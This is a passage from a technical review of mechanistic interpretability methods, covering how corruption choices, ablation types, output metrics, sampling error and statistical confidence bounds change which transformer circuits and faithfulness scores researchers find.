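A swap can reveal only the components that respond to the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt. For "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the options include these:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … Mary | The answer becomes John, who comes second | The answer's name and its position |
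| John, Mary … Mary | The answer becomes John, who comes first | The answer's name but not its position |
| Mary, John … Alice | No name occurs twice | Detection of the repeated name |
| Alice, Bob … Carol | Every name | Anything that depends on the names |

None of these would reveal the parts of the model that detect an English sentence or predict that the next word is a name, since those parts do the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring a model and broad ones for confirming a circuit.

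Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe their work as the first systematic study of such choices. They compared two interventions, replacing a key word with a similar one and adding random noise to the word's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input. An influential earlier study had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-middle MLP layers, where the measured effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With word replacement the peak was hardly visible, and across various settings it was two to five times higher with noise. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper peak, so noise doesn't always exaggerate the effect.

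On the IOI task, adding noise and replacing words picked out different heads. Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in the Name Mover Heads, which put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name in clean runs. When the researchers replaced the repeated name with the other one, these heads behaved normally, attending to the new correct name. When they added noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered 49 percent of the logit difference after noise and 104 percent after word replacement. One early head normally helps by detecting the repeated name, but noise made it look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study, and they recommend replacing words where possible.

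The results also depended on which names were corrupted. Patching usually found only one of the three Name Mover Heads when just the second mention of the repeated name was corrupted, but almost every version of the method found all three when the two names in the opening clause were corrupted instead.

Li and Janson revisited factual recall, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant. They measured how much of the right answer's probability each group of five attention layers could restore at the last word. Layers 30 to 34 restored 43 percent, whereas no group restored more than 20 percent with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 restored under 2 percent on average, compared with 7 percent with noise. The measured effect was therefore concentrated in fewer attention layers with the optimal constant than with noise, although the model and the task were the same.

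### Which output should count?

Researchers can measure an intervention's effect on the right answer's probability, the difference between two logits, the share of correct answers or the whole output distribution. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can miss components that push against the right answer. After they corrupted IOI prompts, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a fall of about 0.027. One of the two heads known to work against the right name produced a fall of only 0.022, so they didn't detect it. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

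The measure can also change where a fact seems to be located. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching MLPs at the last word piece of the subject with the effect at its middle pieces. With noise, the ratio of the last-piece effect to the middle-piece effect was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so probability supports the claim that the last piece matters most and logit difference contradicts it. With word replacement, both ratios were above 1 but differed by a factor of more than three.

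Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference, partly because each component adds to the logits roughly independently of the others. A component that raises one logit by 2 turns a probability of 27 percent into 73 percent, but the same increase turns a probability of 0.2 percent into only 1.5 percent. Accuracy can be even more misleading in an exploratory search, because it attributes the whole effect to whichever component happens to change the answer. Accuracy may be the right measure for confirming a finished circuit, since people usually want to know whether the model answers correctly.

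The logit difference can also mislead. In a corrupted run the model strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower the wrong answer's logit, which may look like a recovery. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

### The IOI circuit at 87 percent, above 100 and below 0

Zhang and Nanda studied how patching finds components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the scores of finished circuits also depend heavily on the choice of method. They identified six choices that define an ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to insert, which positions in the text to ablate, whether to restore or corrupt, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven well-known studies they listed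 had made the same six choices.

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, so information could still pass between the circuit's heads through connections that the circuit doesn't include. They got their score of 87 percent by mean-ablating each head at every position except those where the circuit uses it.

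Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating nodes. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Scores also fell when they tested each part of the circuit across the whole text instead of only at its specified positions. Some combinations scored above 100 percent and others below 0. A score below 0 means that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100 percent.

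A circuit can score above 100 percent without being better than the model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit that leaves out the components working against the right answer can match or exceed the full model's performance, even if it also lacks many of the components that help. A measure that compares the whole output distribution would penalise these omissions, but it also picks up differences unrelated to the task.

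Even details that papers rarely discuss affected the result. The IOI score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more prompts to calculate the average activations; the original study had used about seven per template. The score also depended on whether they averaged the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so their ratio is 100 percent. The individual ratios are 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the averages, which gave lower scores on the real data as well.

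Two other circuits changed in similar ways. One completes parameter names in the documentation of Python functions, in a small model with only attention layers. When Miller and colleagues ablated its edges, it did significantly better with mean ablation than with resampling. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy at roughly 33 percent, the same as guessing. Resampling took it to 0 percent, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. This is the difference between 0 and −1 in the example of the component that outputs 5 or 7. The circuit also scored 0, but this doesn't refute the original study, which was looking for where recall happens and hadn't claimed to find a complete circuit.

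Miller and colleagues then turned to tiny transformers that are built from a known program instead of trained. One of them computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling puts the same information back, so the connection looks unnecessary. An earlier evaluation had tested three search methods based on resampling, using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and all three had seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly. They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task".

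### Results since 2024

In a more recent study, Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for separate circuits for rare and common words, and initially found that circuits had a small advantage on words from their own frequency band. With resampling, the advantage was statistically significant in all five models. With zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. With mean ablation it was not significant in any model. They infer that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from specialised circuits. They also compared selecting nodes with selecting edges under zero ablation. In models with at least 410 million parameters, circuits kept 35 to 90 percent accuracy when every selected component retained all its outgoing connections, but at most 0.5 percent when only the selected connections remained.

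A circuit's size may affect how much its score depends on the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests circuits for the Python task using activations from corrupted prompts. When mean ablation was used instead, circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. The circuits that survived a change of method generally kept most of the model's connections, which suggests that sensitivity grows with the number of connections ablated. If a circuit keeps 95 percent of a model, there are few places where the replacement values can affect the result. Scores for small circuits, which researchers most want to find, would therefore depend most on the choice of method.

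Some findings change little with the kind of intervention. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a language model that sees sums whose answers are all one too high and continues the pattern. Ablating a group of heads made the model return to ordinary addition, with 0 percent accuracy on the altered sums and 100 percent on normal ones, whether the ablation used zeros, averages or values from specific examples. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares several ways of corrupting a protein to study how protein language models detect repeated sequences. The choice changed the size of the circuits, but a circuit found with one kind of corruption stayed about as faithful when tested with another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which ranks heads by how their importance changes once other heads are removed, reports a stable ranking for the IOI task under zeros, averages,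 resampling and random values. Ablating heads one at a time was less stable, with scores ranging from 0.60 with zeros to 0.75 with averages.

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, is a step towards a standard, with one track for finding circuits and another for finding causal variables in a model's activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes how the circuit track scores a method by the area under its faithfulness curve across many circuit sizes, so nobody can choose the one size at which their method looks best. In that competition, combining several search methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked well for finding circuits. Non-linear methods did best at finding variables, although it would be useful to test them on untrained networks too. A common benchmark lets researchers compare methods under the same intervention, but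 it can't show that this intervention suits every claim.

The formula for faithfulness still varies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation and the same kind of scale as Rai and colleagues:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's score by the full model's score. The newer formula first subtracts the fully ablated model's score from both. If the circuit scores 3.0, the full model 3.5 and the fully ablated model 2.0, the original formula gives 86 percent and the newer one gives 67 percent. The newer formula excludes performance that remains when everything is ablated, but it also makes the choice of ablation affect both the numerator and the denominator.

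Researchers still disagree about the best default. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend activation patching over ablation in most situations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that patching made good scores too easy to get and produced unsatisfying circuits, because it misses any component whose activation is the same for both prompts in a pair. The study uses mean ablation instead, but reports that its circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In that test, researchers replace activations with others that their explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if they claim that a neuron detects even numbers, they can replace its activation on 4 with its activation on 8, and the output should not change.

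### Activations the network would never produce

All these methods can put a network into a state that no input would cause. In the example of the component that outputs 5 or 7, zero ablation sets the output far outside its normal range, and mean ablation sets it to 6, which also never occurs. If a later part of the network did something unusual when it received a 6, mean ablation would trigger that behaviour.

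Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that swapping real activations can cause the same problem. Suppose a network's activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1. If the source is the point (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1), replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce points outside the normal region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also examined three common methods, including a version of DAS and SAE reconstruction, and found that each produced activations measurably different from natural ones.

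Such a difference is harmless for many claims if it lies in directions that have no effect on the rest of the network. It can be seriously misleading if it activates a normally silent pathway, as in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues. Grant and colleagues give another example, with three hidden neurons, the third of which computes

h3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network classifies an input as A when the total across its three neurons is positive. The inputs (a, b, c, d) in class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those in class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn B into A, a researcher adds the class A average minus the class B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first class B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs A, as predicted. But the two neurons that normally identify class A stay at 0, and the entire total of 0.5 comes from the third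 neuron, which is 0 for all four original inputs.

Grant and colleagues show that the effect disappears if the researcher moves the altered activation to the nearest mixture of real class A activations. This supports their diagnosis, but the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average for the two class A inputs. The network scores this mixture as 0, so it doesn't count as class A. A mixture of natural activations can therefore be unnatural too, which is also a reason to be cautious about mean ablation.

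An unusual activation can also have effects that a test doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a value from the surrounding context and a third possible answer, C. After the intervention, the network still answers "A" when this value is below 0.75, so the intervention would look successful to a researcher who tested only low values. Between 0.75 and 1, the network answers "C", although no natural input would get that answer in this range.

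Their main remedy changes how DAS learns its map. In the three-digit sum, a swap might be meant to produce a state where x1 + x2 is 5 and x3 is 3. Inputs such as (4, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 3) already have those values. The researcher averages their activations and penalises the map when the swapped activation differs from this average in position or direction. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. On artificial data, a version that used only this criterion cut the distance between the altered and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99 percent with either method. The maps it learned also worked better on classes absent from training.

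That is encouraging, but a smaller difference only reduces the risk of activating a silent pathway, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. The method can't distinguish harmful differences from harmless ones, and the evidence for better generalisation comes from simple artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations in directions that affect the output, and testing it in a range of contexts. Researchers can also compare the neurons that switch on after the intervention with those active in ordinary runs, which would have exposed the problem in the three-neuron example.

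### When is disagreement a warning?

Much of the disagreement between methods is legitimate because they answer different questions. Miller and colleagues suggest using zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the mechanism for deciding to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision is taken for granted and the aim is to learn how the model picks the right name. Joshi and colleagues compare interventions to tools that reveal different properties. For example, only a magnet can distinguish a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one that looks and weighs the same. On this view, different ablations measure different properties of a head, and no single one gives its true importance.

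This defence works only if the claim specifies its estimand, including the intervention. "These heads do the task" doesn't specify an intervention, so a disagreement between reasonable ablations counts against it, as it did for the idea that circuits specialise in words of a certain frequency.

If a researcher predicts in writing that two interventions will give different results, and they do, the difference is evidence about how the network works. For example, in the tiny transformer that counts the letter "x", zero ablation should find an extra connection because that connection carries constant information. With an OR gate, restoring should succeed where corrupting has no effect.

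Disagreement is more worrying when two methods should have given the same answer. If the score depends linearly on a component, resampling from all inputs should give the same average as mean ablation. In the example of 5 and 7, resampling gives −1 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages to 0, the same as mean ablation. If the researcher has used enough samples from the same set of prompts, a large gap between the two in a real network means that later layers respond non-linearly to the replacements. The average may be an unnatural activation, or the resampled values may contradict the rest of the prompt. Neither score then cleanly measures what the component contributes.

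Researchers should take particular care when a head seems to help under one corruption and hurt under another, and should check what it attends to in each run. Zhang and Nanda did this for the early head that looked harmful under noise. They found that its normal attention to the repeated name had largely disappeared, so the negative score did not measure the head's usual function.

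## How much of the variation is sampling error?

Two analyses can also disagree by chance. Suppose a hypothesis has an IIA of 0.85 with one alignment map and 0.79 with another, and each score comes from 100 random swaps. The sampling error in the difference between the scores is typically about 0.05, so a gap of 0.06 would be unsurprising even if the choice of map made no difference. With 10,000 swaps for each map, the typical error falls to about 0.005, and the same gap would be strong evidence that the choice matters.

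Before a researcher attributes a changed result to an assumption, she needs to know how much the result changes when she keeps every assumption fixed and draws new prompts. She can calculate this for a single score, but for a circuit she has to repeat the whole search.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated such searches for GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt. They mostly used EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection and keeps those with the largest effects.

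They created 100 datasets by bootstrapping, drawing prompts at random from the original dataset and allowing repeats. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 15, the index is 15/25, or 0.6. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

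| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new prompts | Overlap, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run | 0.08 |
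| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run | 0.80 |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run | 0.75 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrapping is above 0.8. Only one of the eight circuits meets this threshold, and it has a single connection.

The Llama circuits for IOI give a different output from the full model on about two thirds of the prompts, so they are poor explanations of it. Their instability is therefore weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

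Bootstrapping changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is strange because bootstrapping is supposed to imitate drawing new prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism survives rewording. But for Llama on IOI, the circuit error also fell from 0.66 to 0.15 with new prompts. Such a large fall suggests the datasets differed in some other way, perhaps in size or content. It's therefore hard to say how much of the bootstrap instability another laboratory would see with its own prompts.

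Part of the instability comes from the network rather than from measurement error, because a connection can matter more for some prompts than for others. When Méloux and colleagues patched every connection of GPT-2 small exactly, instead of estimating the effects with gradients, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With plain EAP, the simplest gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

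Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but selecting connections by their average effects brings some of it back. If two connections have average effects of 0.50 and 0.49, each uncertain by 0.05, and the circuit has room for only one, the choice between them is close to random. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, varying the prompts and the settings together. Of 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared at least once, but only 7 appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits.

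Better estimates can make the list more stable. EAP-IG moves gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and multiplies a connection's total change in activation by its average gradient along the way. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first step, where the gradient is 2, and by 3 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives a score of 4 × 1 = 4, although the change in the second step had no effect on the output. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient, which gives 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, its circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Some of the instability therefore came from EAP-IG rather than from the models.

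*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports much higher stability for image classifiers. Its method combines results from 1,000 random deletion masks, and the average overlap across 40 random seeds was 0.973. This shows that the procedure's own randomness has little effect, which is a weaker result than stability on a new set of images.

### Did the settings matter more than the prompts?

Méloux and colleagues also changed the settings of the search while keeping the data fixed. For Llama Instruct, they compared seven configurations with the "median" circuit of the seven. The table gives each circuit's overlap with the median circuit, with its number of connections in brackets:

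| Scoring method | Combined by | Activations replaced with | Greater-Than | IOI | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | sum | corrupted prompt | 0.42 (23) | 0.29 (3) | 0.54 (18) |
| EAP-IG, activations | sum | corrupted prompt | 0.10 (17) | 0.13 (12) | 0.53 (24) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | median | corrupted prompt | 0.09 (10) | 1.00 (6) | 0.84 (21) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | average | 1.00 (28) | 0.18 (7) | 0.96 (24) |
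| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | average by position | 0.30 (33) | 1.00 (6) | 0.81 (22) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | corrupted prompt | 0.57 (16) | 0.18 (7) | 1.00 (25) |
| Gradients at the two endpoints | sum | corrupted prompt | 0.42 (16) | 0.07 (9) | 0.58 (16) |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the methods are not converging on the same circuit. But the circuits are tiny, and the Jaccard index also falls when circuits differ in size, so the disagreement can look larger than it is. The Greater-Than circuit with an overlap of 0.57, for example, has 16 connections, and the median circuit has 28. That overlap requires all 16 to be among the 28, so the two circuits don't contradict each other.

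The table also lacks a baseline for sampling error, though the bootstrap results provide a rough one. Leaving out the median circuit itself, the average overlap in the table is 0.31 for Greater-Than, 0.31 for IOI and 0.71 for agreement. Resampling the prompts with the settings fixed gave corresponding figures of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.69 for the same model. So changing the settings altered the circuits about as much as resampling the prompts did.

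This comparison isn't exact, because the bootstrap figures compare every pair of circuits and the table compares each circuit with a central one. Overlaps between all pairs of the seven circuits would probably be lower. The two lowest scores for Greater-Than are about two standard deviations below the bootstrap average, so those settings may have a real effect. But most of the table is not evidence of sensitivity to the settings. A better experiment would run every configuration on the same 100 resampled datasets and check whether circuits differ more between configurations on the same dataset than between datasets under the same configuration.

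### Sampling effects and changes of question

To tell sampling error from sensitivity, it helps to ask whether unlimited data would remove the difference:

| What changes | Would more data remove the difference? |
|---|---|
| The prompts, drawn from the same source | Yes |
| The random noise, at a fixed amplitude | Yes |
| The gradient method used to estimate each effect | No, because each approximation has its own error |
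| Combining effects by their sum or their median | No, because these are different quantities |
| What replaces an activation | No, because this is a different intervention |
| The amplitude of the noise | No, because this is a different intervention |
| The wording of the prompts | Only if the model handles all the wordings in the same way |

The noise experiment contains both sampling error and variation that comes with a change in the question. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of GPT-2 small's prompts, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. At any one amplitude, different draws of noise gave somewhat different circuits, which is a sampling effect. The overlap between these circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2. The selected components also shifted as the amplitude rose, but raising the amplitude changes the question from which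 connections respond to a slight disturbance to which ones matter when noise obscures most of the prompt.

It is harder to tell whether variation between paraphrases is sampling error. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt and compared the circuits across sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. If the model uses different connections for different sentence forms, a researcher who rewords her prompts is partly studying a different mechanism. The high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found between paraphrases in their variance study doesn't contradict this, because they averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the agreement task.

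*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured both kinds of variation on one scale for IOI in GPT-2 small. Across thousands of combinations of settings, the flip rate, which is the probability that two combinations drawn at random lead to different conclusions, was 0.73. Keeping the same sample of prompts lowered it by 0.0009, while keeping the same output metric lowered it by 0.1377. The conclusions were deliberately coarse, such as "a small circuit, mostly in the late layers", so they could stay the same even if many individual connections changed. New prompts may therefore change a list of connections substantially without changing what a researcher would conclude about the model.

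### How many interventions are enough?

Sampling error is easier to handle for a single score. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, first writes the score as an average:

θ = average of Y(x, i), with x drawn from D and i drawn from Π

D is the input distribution, and Π is the intervention distribution, the rule for sampling interventions. Y is the result of one test, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the three-digit sum, D could be uniform over all 1,000 inputs, Π could be "replace L with its value on a second input drawn uniformly", and Y could be 1 if the output matches the prediction and 0 otherwise. θ is then the IIA over all one million pairs of inputs, and the researcher estimates it from n random pairs.

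Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the estimate is likely to be from θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where log is the natural logarithm. To get within ε of θ, the researcher therefore needs

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and log(40) is about 3.689. For a half-width of 0.05, she divides this by 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005 and gets 737.8, so she needs 738 interventions. Halving the half-width takes four times as many interventions. The formula holds for any network, but only if the draws from D and Π are independent, so 738 swaps among the same ten prompts would not be enough.

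The interval also assumes that she fixes n in advance. In practice she may check the score after 100 swaps, check again after 200, and stop when it looks good. Each check is another chance for the score to pass her threshold by luck, and she stops when it does. If an interval has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong at one planned check, the chance that it is wrong at one or more of many checks may be much higher.

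A confidence sequence solves this problem. It provides an interval for every sample size, and the probability that any of them misses θ is at most 5 percent. The simplest version divides the 5 percent among all the checks, with smaller shares for later ones. This makes each interval wider, so a half-width of 0.05 takes about 4,200 interventions instead of 738.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread in the results, so its intervals are wider than necessary when nearly every swap succeeds. Asiaee therefore also uses betting confidence sequences. For each candidate value of θ, a hypothetical gambler bets against it at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If it is correct, she has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying her stake by 20, so the researcher can reject the candidate if she does. The values that remain form the interval, which narrows much faster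 when the results vary little. In Asiaee's experiments, this cut the number of tests needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 30.

### A real fall and an unsupported reversal

Asiaee's main example is a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. He compressed its second hidden layer from 512 units to 64, 128 or 256, and tested whether the compressed network still behaved like the original under interventions. In each test, he ran the compressed network on one image and, with probability p, replaced each remaining unit's value with its value on a second image. He made the corresponding swap in the original network and checked whether the two networks predicted the same digit.

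Variance-based pruning deletes the units whose activations vary least. Soft intervention replaces the missing units with linear functions of those that remain. Their scores were:

| Units kept | Method | Rare swaps (p = 0.1) | Common swaps (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Soft intervention | 0.929 | 0.462 |
| 64 | Variance-based pruning | 0.633 | 0.364 |
| 128 | Soft intervention | 0.956 | 0.483 |
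| 128 | Variance-based pruning | 0.917 | 0.493 |
| 256 | Soft intervention | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| 256 | Variance-based pruning | 0.990 | 0.689 |

The scores for common swaps come from 5,000 tests each and have an interval of plus or minus 0.046. At 128 units, the score for soft intervention falls from 0.956 with rare swaps to 0.483 with common swaps. This drop is about ten times the interval's half-width, so sampling error can't explain it. The two scores measure different things, because about 13 of the 128 units come from the other image with rare swaps, compared with about 64 with common swaps. A compressed network may therefore be faithful to the original under one intervention distribution but not the other.

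The point estimates at 128 units also reverse, with soft intervention ahead by 0.039 when swaps are rare and behind by 0.010 when they are common. But 0.010 is well inside the interval, so there is no good evidence of a difference when swaps are common. Someone who reported only the point estimates might have tried to explain a reversal that may not be real.

Even the lead of 0.039 could be sampling error, depending on how the researcher collected her data. With 10,000 tests per score, the Hoeffding confidence sequence gives each score an interval with a half-width of about 0.034, so the intervals overlap. If she had committed to 10,000 tests in advance, the half-width would be about 0.014 and the intervals would not overlap.

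With common swaps, soft intervention is more faithful at 64 units and variance-based pruning is more faithful at 256. The intervals don't overlap in either case, so this reversal is unlikely to be sampling error. Which method is more faithful therefore depends on how much of the network the researcher keeps.

Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide to whether two methods differ. It is better to run both methods on the same swaps and compute an interval for the difference. Asiaee did this for soft intervention and random pruning at 256 units, and estimated a difference of 0.033 in favour of soft intervention. The Hoeffding interval, with a half-width of 0.067, includes zero, but the betting interval, with a half-width of 0.016, does not. A difference may therefore be real even if one valid interval for it includes zero.

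Asiaee also varied the metric. At p = 0.5, one compressed network scored 0.674 for the share of matching predictions and 0.578 for a score based on KL divergence, which compares the full output distributions. The intervals did not overlap. At p = 0.2 or below, when swaps are rare, all the metrics gave scores between 0.94 and 0.99 with overlapping intervals. The metrics still measure different quantities, so enough tests would detect even a small difference between them.

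### Three heads or thirteen?

On the IOI task, Asiaee patched activations from clean prompts into runs on corrupted prompts, for sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Average recovery was 0.964 for three Name Mover Heads and 0.972 for the 13-head circuit. After 2,000 tests, the intervals had half-widths of about 0.070 with Hoeffding and 0.005 with betting, so the intervals for these two sets overlap under either method. Betting did separate the 13-head circuit from a 7-head one with average recovery of 0.959, but the difference is only 0.013.

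These results show that restoring three heads brings back most of the behaviour. The other ten heads may still be needed, because the clean activations of late heads already reflect the effects of earlier ones. The intervals are for a modified recovery score, in which Asiaee counts anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0. If two patches recover 1.4 and 0.6, the ordinary average is 1.0, but the modified one is 0.8. He needs a bounded score for the mathematics, but capping scores at 1 hides the cases where a patch overshoots.

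Asiaee tested whether the intervals contain the true score as often as they should. He estimated the true score of one compressed network from 100,000 tests, then ran the procedure 500 times and counted how often the interval contained that score. For the betting intervals, the main text reports rates from 93.0 to 100 percent. The appendix shows that the 93.0 percent rate belongs to a 90 percent interval, under a protocol that checks the result every ten tests and stops at the first chance to reject a chosen value. Under the same protocol, the 95 percent interval contained the true score 96.6 percent of the time and the 99 percent interval 99.2 percent. The betting intervals were as reliable as they should be in this test, but he checked them on only one compressed network.

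The framework also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions she expects to fail, provided she reweights the results. If one kind of swap makes up 10 percent of Π but half of her tests, each of those results should count for one fifth as much. In Asiaee's trials, this was mostly not worth doing. To show that a score was above 0.90, ordinary random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests, and sampling guided by earlier failures took 3,800. To show that a score was low, they took medians of 88 and 118 tests, respectively.

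### Testing many components

A 5 percent error rate applies to each test, so a researcher who tests all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small should expect about seven false discoveries even if none of the heads matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a demonstration of this problem in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found "active" brain regions because they had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

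The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 144 heads, the Hoeffding count for a half-width of 0.05 rises from 738 to 1,732 interventions per head. For the 12 MNIST scores at p = 0.5, the interval grows only from 0.046 to about 0.049. These increases are small enough that there is little excuse for leaving the correction out. A researcher who picks the best of many circuits should also test that circuit on new prompts, because the top score in a large search is usually due partly to chance.

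### Comparing with random networks

An interval shows how precisely a researcher has measured a score, but not whether a meaningless explanation could have scored as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends applying the same method to networks with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues did for alignment maps. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

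Méloux and colleagues tried this with probes on BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing in every layer, with large effects, but in no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 20 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech still beat the random copies in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from the activations of a Pythia model, and the final layers beat a baseline that kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. Keeping the embeddings makes the baseline harder to beat, so the result also depends on the choice of baseline.

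With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer is non-significant at the 5 percent level if even one random network does as well as the trained one. With a Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers, at least 239 random networks would be needed for any layer to reach significance.

SAE features should also be compared with features from a model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes the reverse control, which uses a trained language model but fixes part of the SAE, such as its feature directions, at random values.

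Random circuits can also serve as a baseline, but the result depends on circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, conclusions flipped less often for discovered circuits (0.27) than for random ones (0.42). Without this restriction, they flipped more often for discovered circuits (0.73) than for random circuits of matching sizes (0.68). The unrestricted comparison is misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, so all such circuits lead to the same conclusion.

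### What an interval cannot settle

None of these methods can show that a researcher has chosen the right quantity, as Asiaee acknowledges. In the three-digit sum, the hypothesis that L carries x1 + x2 passed every swap when all the pairs shared x2, although L carried only x1. After 738 such swaps, the researcher can report an IIA of 1.00 with an error of at most 0.05, and after 20,000 the error is at most 0.01. The interval is correct for the pairs she chose, even though the hypothesis is false. More swaps of the same kind would only make her more confident, but a single pair with different values of x2 would give an output that her hypothesis does not predict.

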